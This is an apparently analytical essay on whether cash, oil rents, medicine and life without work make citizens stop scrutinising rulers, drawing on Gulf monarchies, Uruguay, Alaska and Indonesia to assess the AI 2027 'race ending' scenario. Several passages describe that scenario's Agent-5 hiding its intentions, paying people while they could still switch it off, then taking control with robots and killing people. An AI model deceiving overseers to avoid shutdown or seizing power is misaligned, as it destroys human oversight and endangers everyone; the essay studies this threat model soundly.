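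Even this evidence mostly concerns allegations that somebody has already made or could make after a little investigation. Nyhan considers it impossible to measure the full set of possible scandals because it includes misconduct that nobody has observed. Agent-5's disloyalty in 2028 is an example, so no poll could record how the public would have reacted to it. A reporter with plenty of time and a hostile opposition to quote would still have needed a source.

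## Gulf monarchies that pay their citizens

Unlike the Latin American presidents in the approval studies, a king with enough oil does not need voters to elect him or taxpayers to fund him. For more than half a century, the Gulf monarchies have given their citizens cheap energy, free hospitals and government jobs while taxing them very little. If comfort stops people from questioning those in power, the effect should be easier to see in Kuwait or Saudi Arabia than in Brazil after a few good years.

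### How oil income could buy quiet

The Iranian economist Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its current meaning in 1970, when he applied it to states that receive large payments from foreign companies and governments. Rent here means income from owning something, such as an oil field, and it takes little work to earn. Hazem Beblawi, an economist who later became Egypt's prime minister, tightened the definition in *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987). Under his definition, rent must dominate the economy and come from abroad, only a few people may help produce it, and the government must be its main recipient. The Arab oil states of the 1980s easily met these conditions. Oil supplied more than 90% of their government revenue and employed 2–3% of their workers.

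Giacomo Luciani, who edited *The Rentier State* with Beblawi in 1987, contrasted "production" states with "allocation" states. A production state depends on taxing its own economy, so it needs people to work, earn and pay. This lets them bargain with the state, and many historians trace the parliaments of England and France to such bargaining. An allocation state sells oil to foreigners and only has to distribute the proceeds. Its citizens lack that leverage because they have nothing to withhold. They also have less reason to ask how the ruler spends the money, since none of it came from them.

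Only the second half of this argument is about contentment. Citizens without leverage may be furious and still achieve nothing, and if they have given up, they look much like satisfied citizens to an outsider.

In the early 1950s Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait began buying land from notable families at prices largely unrelated to market value, to give them a stake in the new state. Later Gulf governments offered government jobs to nearly any citizen who wanted one. They also required foreign firms to sell through local agents and foreign professionals to work under a local sponsor, who took a share of the earnings. Beblawi concluded that citizenship had become a financial asset. Foreigners did much of the productive work but had no political rights.

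The Kuwaiti stock boom that Beblawi describes distracted people from their officials' conduct, but only until they lost money. In the early 1980s, Kuwaitis speculated wildly on an informal stock exchange, the Souk al-Manakh, paying with post-dated cheques that they kept rolling over. People left their jobs to trade. Beblawi recalls that people stopped talking about politics, and even gossiped less, because everyone was talking about share prices. Several members of the government and parliament were deeply involved in the speculation. The market crashed in 1982, and in 1985 a newly elected parliament forced the justice minister, a member of the ruling family, to resign over compensation paid after the crash. The emir dissolved that parliament the following year.

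### Three effects of oil, and how Ross tested them

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) sorts the explanations for authoritarian rule in oil states into three effects. In the rentier effect, low taxes weaken citizens' demand for a say in government, and generous spending weakens it further. Governments may also use oil money to keep independent groups from forming. In the repression effect, citizens want democracy as much as people elsewhere do, but oil pays for the soldiers and police who stop them. In the modernisation effect, economic growth usually brings schooling and specialised jobs, which make people better organised and harder for elites to ignore, but oil can make a country rich without changing how most people live and work.

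Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, with democracy scored from 0 to 10. He predicted each country's score from its fuel exports five years earlier as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), allowing for income, religion, membership of the club of rich industrial nations and the country's previous score. Oil exports lowered the score, while higher income raised it. The predicted change after an oil discovery is therefore

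−0.0346 × (oil exports as % of GDP) + 0.922 × ln(new income ÷ old income),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a country of 20 million people with an average income of $1,720, which makes an economy of $34.4 billion. New exports of $10 billion a year would enlarge the economy to $44.4 billion, of which oil would be 22.5%. The oil costs the country 0.78 points and the extra income returns 0.24, for a net loss of 0.54 points. In a country that started at $8,000 a head, Ross put the loss at only 0.16. This fits the absence of any visible harm to democracy from large oil discoveries in Norway, Britain and the United States.

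Ross then tested the three effects by adding measures of each to the model to see whether oil's influence shrank. Adding taxes reduced it by 17%, government consumption by 7% and military spending by 6%. Most of oil's influence remained unexplained. Higher taxes went with more democracy, but only for a year or so, which suggests that people respond to a tax rise at once or not at all. The evidence that oil holds back modernisation was weak. He calls these tests suggestive, and they do not show whether money or force matters more.

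Some scholars doubt even that taxation leads to representation. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever made people demand that rulers account for how they spent the money. In Waterbury's view, heavy taxes caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy.

### Whether oil is really to blame

Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden in many ways besides oil, so researchers who compare countries can mistake the effects of those other differences for effects of oil. A standard remedy, called "fixed effects", is to compare each country only with its own past. Ross tried this and reported in a footnote that oil's influence was no longer statistically significant.

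In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they classed 45 as unharmed or even helped, and only eight as possibly harmed.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that the 53 countries had no comparison group. Many had become more democratic, but countries without oil had done so much faster. They also argued that most of the two centuries offered little evidence about how oil affects democracy. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies also captured most of the profit from oil in developing countries.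 Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts, and the profits began going to the state.

From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross defined oil producers as countries producing at least $500 of oil per person. The change after 1980 also appeared when they used fixed effects. Ranjit Lall later filled gaps in the data with statistical estimates and also concluded that oil hindered democracy only after the nationalisations.

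The timing is good evidence for the rentier argument, because the oil had been there all along and only the recipients of the income changed. It is less convincing as evidence about the Gulf. One of Andersen and Ross's graphs follows the eleven countries that were already large producers in 1960. Six of them lie on the Persian Gulf, and two, the United States and Canada, had little room to become more democratic. Latin America is also an exception, since dictatorships there were more likely to democratise if they had oil, according to work by Thad Dunning described in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*

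*The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) argues that petroleum helps authoritarian governments last, and on balance the evidence supports this modest claim. But the data record forms of government, and a ruler can stay in power even if people keep asking questions.

*The Political Resource Curse* (Fernanda Brollo, Tommaso Nannicini, Roberto Perotti and Guido Tabellini, 2013) bears more directly on scrutiny. It studies Brazilian towns that receive money from the central government according to their population. The amount jumps at fixed thresholds, so a town just above a threshold gets noticeably more than a nearly identical town just below it. Federal auditors had inspected towns chosen by lottery, so the measure of corruption did not depend on complaints or press coverage. Larger transfers led to more corruption and to less educated challengers to the mayor, yet sitting mayors were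 more likely to win re-election.

Brollo and her co-authors argue that this happens because voters see the services but not the whole budget. A mayor with extra money can provide a decent clinic and still steal, and voters take the clinic as evidence of good government. They miss the theft rather than forgive it, and they need not feel grateful for the clinic. This happened in a democracy with competitive elections, so it may be a better guide to American voters than any example from the Gulf.

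### Three rulers in 2011

In early 2011 protesters overthrew the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, and Gulf rulers had reason to worry. Three of them made large payments to their citizens that year, with very different results. The amounts per citizen below are rough and assume six people per family in Bahrain. The Saudi sum was spread over several years, and much of it went into construction.

| Country | Promise in early 2011 | Rough value per citizen | What followed |
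|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | About $130 billion in two packages | $7,000 | Little protest outside the Eastern Province |
| Bahrain | 1,000 dinars per family | $440 | A mass uprising, put down by force |
| Kuwait | 1,000 dinars per citizen, free basic food | $3,600 | Protesters entered parliament; the prime minister resigned |

King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced the first package, worth about $37 billion, on 23 February. Activists had called for a "day of rage" on 11 March. The interior ministry banned demonstrations, the country's senior clerics declared them un-Islamic, and police filled the centre of Riyadh. One man is known to have turned up at the planned protest site there. He told foreign reporters that he wanted freedom, and the police arrested him.

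The king announced the second and much larger package, about $93 billion, a week after the protest had failed, so it cannot explain the empty streets of 11 March, though it may have discouraged later attempts. The package also makes it hard to separate the effect of money from that of force, since it included 60,000 new jobs at the interior ministry and extra funds for the religious establishment that had condemned protest. Despite both packages, members of the Shia minority in the oil-rich Eastern Province demonstrated for about two years, during which some twenty people died.

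In Bahrain, King Hamad promised his payment on 11 February, three days before a planned protest, but it had no visible calming effect. A Sunni family rules the country, which has a Shia majority, and the protesters wanted an elected government and an end to discrimination in jobs and housing, which a single payment could not provide. By some estimates, more than 100,000 people joined the largest marches, in a country with fewer than 600,000 citizens. Police killed several protesters when they cleared the main camp on 17 February, but the crowds returned. In mid-March, about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates arrived, the king declared a state of emergency, and his forces cleared the camp permanently. An official commission of inquiry later counted 35 deaths up to mid-April and documented torture.

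Kuwait paid far more per person than Bahrain. Emir Sabah announced the grant in January to mark several national anniversaries, before the revolts had reached the Gulf, so it may not have been a response to unrest. In the following months newspapers reported suspiciously large deposits in the bank accounts of members of parliament, and the opposition accused the government of buying votes. On 16 November protesters demanding the prime minister's resignation forced their way into the parliament building while thousands gathered outside. The prime minister resigned on 28 November, and the opposition won the next election.

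Kuwaitis had received a month's worth of a good salary from the state, yet ten months later they were still angry about corruption and still questioning officials. But they targeted the prime minister and left the emir's position alone. Wealth may have helped limit their demands, but Kuwait's elected parliament and relatively free press are at least as likely a reason, because they gave people a way to remove a government without attacking the monarchy.

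### Money against force

Money alone doesn't explain these outcomes. If it did, Kuwait would have been much quieter than Bahrain. Kuwait saw less bloodshed, but its protest movement succeeded, while Bahrain's was put down by force after foreign troops arrived. In Riyadh, the protest ban, the clerics and the police came before most of the money, so they probably mattered more on the day of the planned protest.

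The money's effect is harder to see because it keeps people from considering protest in the first place. A Saudi with a government job and a subsidised house has something to lose, and so does the rest of the family. This would leave the police with fewer protesters to face and less need for force. But the same citizen may stay home for fear of prison, and nobody can tell from an empty square which motive kept people away. The most reasonable reading is that money reduced the number of protesters and force dealt with those who came anyway. In Bahrain, where a large excluded group had strong political grievances, money did not reduce the number much.

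Later events suggest that payments were never the only thing keeping Gulf citizens quiet. According to the Baker Institute's *Subsidy Reform and Tax Increases in the Rentier Middle East*, scholars expected the pact between rulers and citizens to unravel if the rulers stopped paying, and during the low oil prices of 1986 to 2004 none of the six Gulf monarchies dared to raise energy prices or bring back taxes. Several have done so since. Saudi Arabia raised fuel and electricity prices, then introduced a 5% value-added tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020. Saudis gained no elected legislature in return, and no uprising followed. The government had offset some of the early increases with monthly allowances, but it had also jailed many prominent critics.

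Some observers doubt that these countries are still rentier states. The Emirati academic Abdulkhaleq Abdulla describes the Gulf economies as "post-oil and post-rentier". The Belfer Center (2026) considers a transition to a productive economy a remote prospect for the region, but warns against underestimating the region's capacity to survive as it is.

### Kuwait loses its parliament

On 10 May 2024 Emir Mishal of Kuwait dissolved a parliament elected five weeks earlier and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Almost nobody protested, although Kuwaitis had removed a prime minister in 2011 and had held some of the largest demonstrations in their history in 2012, over a change to the voting rules.

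The decree came with no special payment, so gratitude for one cannot explain the calm. Many Kuwaitis were tired of the parliament. They had voted four times in less than four years, and disputes between legislators and ministers had blocked economic plans while neighbouring countries built new cities. Some citizens openly welcomed the suspension. This resembles performance legitimacy, the acceptance of a government for its results, except that the emir was relying on results he had yet to deliver.

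Fear is the other explanation. Criticising the emir is a crime in Kuwait, and prosecutors soon detained a former legislator, Waleed al-Tabtabai, who had objected to the decree. Over the following year the government also stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many of them women who had acquired it through marriage. Kuwaiti citizenship brings a job, a house and free medical care, so losing it is a financial disaster as well as a legal one, and the state can use that threat to control people without sending soldiers.

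It may still be too early to conclude that the calm means Kuwaitis consent. An earlier emir closed parliament in 1986, and Kuwaitis did not begin gathering in large numbers to demand its return until more than three years later.

### Oil income and AI income

Several writers have applied the rentier argument to AI. *The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies invest in ordinary people largely because they need those people's work. It predicts that once AI does the work, the powerful will neglect everyone else, as happens in some oil states. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from taxes to labour and soldiers, which states have also needed from their people. Both works are mainly about people losing leverage, so their warnings would apply even to a discontented and well-informed population.

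An American AI economy would not quite count as a rentier economy under Beblawi's definition, because the income arises at home. But his reason for excluding domestic income supports the comparison. He held that rent from inside a country needs a vigorous productive sector to sustain it, and such a sector normally contains workers and business owners whom the state cannot ignore. In the race ending, the productive sector is vigorous but has fewer and fewer people in it. Gulf states already rely on foreign workers who produce much of the wealth and have no vote. An AI workforce could also replace the citizens' own labour entirely.

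The statistical results should reassure Americans only a little. They show dictatorships lasting longer, but offer little evidence on whether old democracies decay. Norway found oil after it had built strong institutions, and it remains a democracy. But it still taxes its people heavily and depends on their work, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a democratic state no longer needs its citizens' taxes or labour. Andersen and Ross's finding about nationalisation suggests that it matters who receives the income. As long as AI profits go mainly to private companies, the government still has to bargain for its share. In the race ending it gets that share, since tax revenue keeps pace with the economy.

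Unlike the Gulf monarchies when they began paying their citizens, the United States would also already have an educated population and many independent organisations, and two years of basic income would hardly undo that. But paid work would disappear quickly, and according to modernisation theory, paid work gives people bargaining power and practice in thinking for themselves.

The oil comparison may understate the danger, because Gulf monarchs depend on people for repression, while Agent-5's successor has robots by the end of 2029 that do not desert. The Saudi king needed police to turn up and clerics to speak for him, and the king of Bahrain had to borrow soldiers. Rulers can lose such support despite enormous oil revenue, as the Shah of Iran did in 1979.

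Gulf rulers were most generous in 2011, after revolts nearby had shown them what angry citizens could do. In AI 2027, Agent-5 would have a similar motive to pay people well while they could still switch it off. It loses that motive once it has the robots, though the payments continue until the killing begins.

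## Cash, medicine and life without work

Gulf rulers sent money and police at the same time, so no one can say what the money did on its own. Researchers can sometimes measure the effect of a benefit when a lottery or a cutoff gives it to one person but not to a nearly identical neighbour. Such studies exist for cash and medicine, two of the race ending's three gifts to ordinary people. The third, a comfortable life without work, is harder to test, but surveys of people who lose their jobs or retire give some idea of its effects.

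### A government that paid the poor

The Frente Amplio, a left-wing coalition, took power in Uruguay in March 2005, after a severe economic crisis. It soon launched PANES, a temporary programme for the country's poorest households. PANES paid each household about $70 a month, more than half of what the average applicant reported earning before the programme. Most of these households also got a debit card for food. The programme reached nearly 10% of Uruguayan households and ended in December 2007.

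*Government Transfers and Political Support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2009) measured how this affected the government's popularity. Officials predicted each applicant's income from details such as schooling, housing and household appliances, then admitted those below a cutoff. Households couldn't tailor their answers to the formula, because researchers worked it out only after the answers had been collected. Families just below the cutoff were therefore much like those just above it, except that they received the money.

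The researchers compared 1,942 households near the cutoff. About eighteen months into the programme, interviewers asked whether the government was better than the previous one, the same or worse. With "the same" counted as half support, support was about 91% among recipients and 77% among those who had narrowly missed out. The gap was 11 to 14 percentage points, depending on the statistical model, or 11 to 13 in the version that Manacorda and colleagues published in 2011.

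The political effect outlasted the payments. In early 2008, up to three months after PANES ended, former recipients were still 8 to 12 points more supportive of the government. Their incomes had been 18% higher than the other group's in 2007, but that gap had since closed. The programme that replaced PANES enrolled both groups at the same rate, and only 3% of recipients had thought PANES was a permanent income.

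Gratitude could explain this, but Manacorda and colleagues show that learning could too. Voters don't know which groups a new government cares about, so they treat a payment as evidence. Suppose a household starts out expecting nothing and gives that belief half the weight of one real experience. The monthly payment it expects in future is then

(total of the payments observed) ÷ (0.5 + number of programmes observed).

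PANES was worth about $89.50 a month, including the food card. After it ends, a recipient household expects 89.50 ÷ 1.5, or about $60, while a rejected household expects nothing. Both then receive the same $67 from the new programme. The former recipient now expects 156.50 ÷ 2.5, or about $63, and the rejected household expects 67 ÷ 2.5, or about $27. The gap has shrunk from $60 to $36 but hasn't closed.

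This is good evidence that people credit a government that pays them, which is the second link in the chain that many readers infer from *AI 2027*. The evidence that they also ask fewer questions is weaker. Large majorities in both groups thought that PANES had paid some people who did not deserve it, though recipients were less likely to say so. Recipients were also more likely to approve of the programme, at 84% compared with 58% of the other group. People do seem to judge an arrangement less harshly when it benefits them, but a household can prefer this government to the last one and still want it audited. The surveys did not measure whether recipients had stopped caring about corruption or about what officials were doing.

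### A thousand dollars a month from a charity

A large American trial gave people money unconnected to the government. The 19th (2024) reports that OpenResearch, a nonprofit laboratory founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ran it from 2020 to 2023. The trial gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 low-income adults chosen by lottery, and $50 a month to a comparison group of 2,000.

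*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, by David Broockman and his co-authors, reports that the money did not change how much people took part in politics. Richer Americans vote more than poorer ones, but the trial was large enough to rule out an effect on turnout as big as that difference would suggest. Economic views, trust in government and support for democracy largely stayed the same. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, the researchers took turnout from official records rather than relying on people's memories of having voted.

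Recipients did like their state's governor a little more, although the governor had nothing to do with the payments. They also felt warmer towards their own and other racial groups, by about 2 points on a scale of 0 to 100. OpenResearch suggests "mood misattribution", meaning that people in a good mood judge everything around them more kindly, including politicians who didn't cause it. If so, the boom in AI 2027 would make the President more popular, though perhaps not by much, even among people who knew an AI had produced it.

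The trial counts against the idea that comfort makes people politically passive. Almost all the recipients said the cash had not changed their political participation. Some did withdraw from politics, and one said that her "personal peace" mattered more than events outside. But people who received only $50 a month gave the same kinds of reasons for withdrawing, such as stress and disgust with division.

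Uruguay and the American trial differ in many ways, but the most plausible reason for their different results is who paid. Broockman (2024) notes that participants in the American trial knew the money did not come from the government. Rendleman and Yoder, in *Do Government Benefits Affect Officeholders’ Electoral Fortunes?*, studied government money in the form of state tax credits for low-paid workers. American states introduced these credits at different times, which allows a comparison of states before and after. Governors who introduced a credit gained votes and approval, but the gain faded after the first few years.

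Permanent payments may work differently from three-year ones. A casino that opened on Cherokee land in North Carolina in the 1990s shares its profits with tribal members, which raised household incomes by about $4,000 a year. According to *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, parents voted as often as before, and children from the poorer families voted more as adults. Voting is only a rough measure of scrutiny, but if regular money made people less interested in politics, some decline in voting should have appeared over two generations.

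### What Alaskans defend

Alaska has run the longest experiment with a dividend for everyone. The state saves part of its oil income in the Permanent Fund, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly share of the fund's earnings. Jay Hammond, the governor who created the dividend, wanted people to have a personal stake in the fund so that they would stop politicians from spending it.

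In that respect he succeeded. In 1999 Alaska's leaders asked voters whether the state could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and about 83% said no. In 2016, after a collapse in oil prices had left a large budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator and two former legislators sued him and lost in the state's supreme court the next year. Walker's popularity fell, and he abandoned his campaign for re-election in October 2018, shortly after his lieutenant governor had resigned over an unrelated matter. Mike Dunleavy won the election after promising to restore the full dividend and pay back what people had lost.

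Dunleavy then tried to fund larger dividends by cutting public services. In 2019 he vetoed more than $400 million of state spending, including about $130 million for the University of Alaska. Opponents gathered some 49,000 signatures in the first stage of a campaign to recall him, so many Alaskans cared about more than the size of the cheque. But the campaign never reached a vote. Dunleavy was re-elected in November 2022, about seven weeks after the state began paying $3,284 per person, the largest payment in its history.

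Alaskans were much slower to notice misconduct that did not touch the dividend. In 2006, executives of the oil services company VECO were bribing state legislators while the legislature was rewriting the state's oil tax. The tax determined how much oil money the state would collect, so residents had a strong financial reason to pay attention. The FBI uncovered the bribery using wiretaps and hidden cameras. People did react once it was public. Several legislators went to prison, and the legislature raised the oil tax in 2007 under Sarah Palin, who had run for governor as an opponent of corruption.

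So the dividend seems to make citizens guard the payment, and they still care about officials' conduct once somebody exposes it. But it does little to help them discover hidden wrongdoing such as bribery, which takes an investigator to find, whereas residents notice a smaller cheque at once. In the race ending the cheques keep growing, so a public that watches only its payments would have no reason for alarm before 2030.

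### Whose money is it?

The theory of the rentier state predicts that people watch their taxes more closely than oil money. Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, tested this in experiments with 1,863 citizens in Indonesia as part of a public awareness campaign. She varied whether people thought about their government's revenue as taxes or as a windfall, and whether they received information about how the government spent the money. According to the Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?*, an announcement of a talk by Paler, people were more willing to monitor and punish the government when they paid taxes.

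The difference between taxes and windfalls disappeared when people learned how the government spent the money. They reacted strongly whatever its source, according to PoliSciData's summary of Paler's study. This matters for AI 2027 because it fits inattention better than forgiveness. The windfall made people less likely to look for bad spending, but they still cared about it once they knew. The finding also seems fairly solid, since a re-analysis of Paler's data reproduced seven of eight claims, according to FORRT, a project that tracks replications.

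Lucy Martin argues that taxpayers resent waste more because taxes make them feel poorer than they ought to be, and psychologists find that a loss usually hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Suppose that losses count double. An untaxed citizen should receive services worth $20 from oil money, but an official steals half. She is still $10 better off than before, so the theft has only reduced her gain by $10. Her neighbour pays $20 in tax for the same services. After the same theft he is $10 worse off than before, which feels like losing $20 and makes him twice as angry as she is.

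In laboratory games in Uganda, Martin found that taxing people raised their willingness to punish leaders by 12% overall, and by 30% among those with the most experience as taxpayers. Her theory also explains Alaska fairly well. Residents had come to count on their dividends after decades of receiving them, so the 2016 cut felt like a loss even though they had never paid the money in.

In *Taxation without Representation?*, De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues ran the same experiment on large representative samples in Ghana and Uganda and found no tax effect. They gave people the chance to sign petitions and donate money to have government revenue monitored. About half did so, and people were no more likely to do it for taxes than for oil money or foreign aid. Half is a high rate for something that takes effort or money, and it is hard to reconcile with the quiet population that rentier theory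 predicts.

The same team offers two reasons in *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes*. First, Ghanaians and Ugandans pay much of their tax as value-added tax, which shopkeepers include in prices, so many people hardly notice it. Second, they feel strongly that all public money belongs to them, whatever its source. In *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*, De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) develop the first reason, arguing that hidden taxes may produce much less popular pressure than visible ones.

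De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) test the second in *Owning It*. In games in both countries and in a nationally representative survey experiment in Uganda, people who felt more ownership over public money demanded more accountability for it. Alvarado et al. (2024), who studied the idea in rural Peruvian villages, point out that a government or campaigner could create this feeling even where nobody pays tax. On this view, taxes made Paler's taxpayers more vigilant by making them feel like owners, and citizens of an oil state could be just as vigilant if they felt the same way.

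The ownership argument gives some hope for a country living on AI profits. If Americans felt they owned those profits, because the systems had learned from human writing or because each citizen held shares, as some proposals from AI companies suggest, they might watch the money closely. In the race ending they do argue about how to share the wealth. But Alaskans' sense that they own their oil made them better at guarding the dividend than at watching the legislature. People who feel like owners will ask where the money went, and that would not expose Agent-5, which pays everybody generously and is hiding its intentions rather than a theft.

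### Bed nets and gratitude

In *AI 2027*, new medicines arrive every week by 2028. Nobody has measured how so many cures would affect a government's popularity, but a campaign against malaria in Tanzania is a reasonably close comparison. In 2010 and 2011 the authorities handed out bed nets across the country. By chance, a national household survey was under way at the same time, so some people were interviewed shortly before the nets reached their area and others shortly after. Croke compared the two groups in *The impact of mass bed net distribution programs on politics* and found large improvements in approval of local politicians, especially where malaria was common. The effect was largest soon after people got their nets, and a smaller effect lasted up to six months.

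An earlier version of *The Impact of Mass Bed Net Distribution Programs on Politics* also found no gain in approval from a campaign in 2008 and 2009 that gave nets mainly to children under five. The gain from the later campaign came mostly from villages where the opposition was dominant and from nets that arrived in the rainy season, when malaria was on people's minds. People seem to reward politicians for help with a problem that worries them at the time. Surprise may also matter, since voters in opposition villages probably expected less from the government.

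New medicines every week could renew this goodwill before it faded. Suppose, for illustration, that one medicine arrived each week and raised approval by 0.2 points, and that half of this effect wore off every eight weeks. Approval would rise, then level off about 2.4 points above where it started, once each week's gain only replaced what had worn off. A life-saving drug would raise approval more among the families of the people it saved. But people would also come to expect new cures, and healthy people have little reason to be grateful for a drug against a disease they have never had.

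Health aid such as bed nets can win approval without making people less politically active. In Oregon, better health care if anything made people slightly more active. A 2008 lottery there gave some poor, uninsured adults the chance to apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein found that gaining coverage raised turnout in that year's presidential election by about 7%, though the effect did not last to the next election.

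### Losing work but keeping the income

AI 2027's claim that people are "happy to be replaced" looks implausible at first, because unemployment is among the most damaging things to happiness and lost wages explain only part of the damage. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) uses a German survey that has asked the same people every year to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. It compares older workers with themselves over time, holding income and other circumstances constant. Unemployment just before retirement still lowered satisfaction by about 0.3 points for men and 0.25 for women. Other spells of unemployment lowered it by about 0.6 points for men, while the effect on women was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

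If pay were all that mattered, these people should have become happier, since they had gained free time. The researchers draw their explanation from the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, who divide a person's well-being into what comes from consumption and leisure and what comes from living up to society's expectations of people like oneself, which they call "identity utility". Society expects adults of working age to have jobs, so an unemployed person keeps falling short of that expectation, however generous the benefits are.

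Retirement offers a way to test this, because long-term unemployed people who retire still have no job and about the same income, but nobody expects them to work anymore. Hetschko and colleagues followed 696 people who retired from long-term unemployment and more than 2,100 who retired from a job.

| Life satisfaction (0–10) | Year before retiring | First year retired | Share who became more satisfied | Share who became less satisfied |
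|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term unemployed | 6.12 | 6.47 | 43% | 27% |
| Employed | 7.17 | 7.16 | 31% | 31% |

The average unemployed person gained about a third of a point from retiring, which was mainly a change of label. The gain remained when the researchers allowed for changes in health, income and family life, and for the end of job-hunting. It was clearest among men. Women who had been through an earlier long spell of unemployment gained about as much as men, while other women gained almost nothing. German rules forced many people on means-tested benefits to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension, so the result does not depend only on people who chose a good moment to retire. A poster by Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb reports an even larger gain among people whose retirement was outside their control.

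In a 2010 study that Hetschko and colleagues describe, long-term unemployed people had about as much pleasure in an ordinary day as people with jobs, because they filled the working hours with things they liked better. But they were much less satisfied with their lives as a whole. Andrew Clark found that in Britain the gap in well-being between people with and without jobs was smaller in regions where unemployment was high. Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive found that the gap was also smaller in regions with a weaker work ethic, which they measured by each region's support for cutting unemployment benefits in a referendum.

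### If nobody is expected to work

These findings could favour the scenario. If unemployment hurts mainly because society expects people to work, the hurt should fade once AI does nearly everything and that expectation disappears. A displaced worker in 2029 would have more money and free time than before, and no reason for shame. In a VoxEU summary, the same researchers attribute the major portion of unemployment's long-term psychological harm to the loss of identity. On that reading, "happy to be replaced" is a reasonable forecast for a society that no longer expects people to work.

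Retirement, though, makes life without work look better than it would be for a 30-year-old replaced by an AI, because most pensioners have worked for decades and feel they have earned their rest. The smaller gap in regions with high unemployment could also arise partly because people with jobs there are more worried about losing them. The German retirees had been less satisfied than their peers even while they still had jobs, so unemployment explains only part of their unhappiness.

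Expectations about work may also change more slowly than jobs disappear. In the race ending, mass job losses begin around 2028, and within about two years hardly anyone does useful work. In the American cash trial, *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* found some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, report that the payments lowered labour market participation by only 4.1 percentage points. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe some people in 2029 performing "a charade of doing their job", which suggests that those people still care about having one.

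Unhappiness would not necessarily make people more watchful. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the only large factory had closed. They wondered whether unemployment would make people rebellious, and found mostly resignation. Villagers had far more time to read but borrowed about half as many library books, and the political clubs lost members. Marienthal was desperately poor, so a generous income might have kept its people more active. But if the expectation of work survived in the race ending, people who lost their jobs could be miserable and still not challenge Agent-5.

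## Indonesia under Suharto and Singapore

Unlike the Uruguayans who liked their government better after it sent them money, Indonesians could not vote out their ruler, Suharto, a general who held power from 1967 to 1998. He relied on performance legitimacy, asking them to accept his rule because of what he delivered, above all rising incomes.

A ruler whom people accept only for his results has little claim to office when those results fail. Since nobody can replace him by ordinary means, anger about prices easily becomes anger about the whole regime. An elected president in a recession still has a claim to office because he won an election, and his opponents can wait for the next one.

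Nearly all autocrats claim to provide welfare and security. *Identity, procedures, performance* (von Soest and Grauvogel, 2017) used experts' assessments of 98 states between 1991 and 2010 and found that regimes of every type stressed their success in doing so. But few rely on that claim alone. *The three pillars of stability* (Gerschewski, 2013) lists it alongside repression and co-optation, or buying off people who could cause trouble. Suharto used all three at once, so quiet in Indonesia does not by itself show that Indonesians were content.

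### Rulers who need to look competent

Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, describe rulers who depend on a reputation for competence more than on fear. In their theory, ordinary people can't observe whether a ruler is competent. They judge by their living standards, by propaganda and by what they hear from a small "informed elite" that knows the truth. If the public decides that the ruler is incompetent, it overthrows him, so an incompetent ruler has to bribe or censor the elite. He pays for this with money that would otherwise have raised living standards.

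A hypothetical example shows why a slump is dangerous. Suppose that a competent ruler produces growth of between 2% and 8% a year, depending on luck, and an incompetent one between −4% and 6%. People who see 5% growth can't tell which kind of ruler they have. An incompetent ruler who gets 5% can spend two points of it on bribes and propaganda, leave the public with 3%, and pass for competent. If he gets only 3%, the same spending leaves the public with 1%, which no competent ruler would produce. If he saves the money instead, the elite is free to tell the public he is incompetent. *How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) reaches the same conclusion with a formal model, in which incompetent dictators survive as long as economic shocks are not too large.

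Using the Gallup World Poll for 2006 to 2017, Guriev and Treisman found that people with higher education in authoritarian states approved of their leaders less than other citizens did, even though they were more satisfied with their own lives. They were apparently more critical because they knew more. For example, they were more aware of censorship, by almost 8 percentage points where the press was least free. A university degree is only a rough sign of political knowledge, and some people may hide their views from pollsters, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that contentment alone silences people.

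The economy still matters to the public as a whole. In *The Popularity of Authoritarian Leaders*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) report that approval follows economic performance in autocracies, as it does in democracies. They also report that covert censorship is associated with higher approval, but that ratings fall when citizens notice it.

### Thirty years of growth after a massacre

Suharto fits this theory awkwardly, because his rule began with one of the worst mass killings of the twentieth century. After a failed coup in late 1965, which the army blamed on Indonesia's large Communist Party, soldiers and civilian militias killed suspected communists across the country. TIME's *The Family Firm* (1999) put the deaths at up to 500,000, and some historians estimate as many as a million. The army also imprisoned hundreds of thousands of people, many for years without trial. Anyone who later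 thought of opposing Suharto knew what had happened to his earlier opponents.

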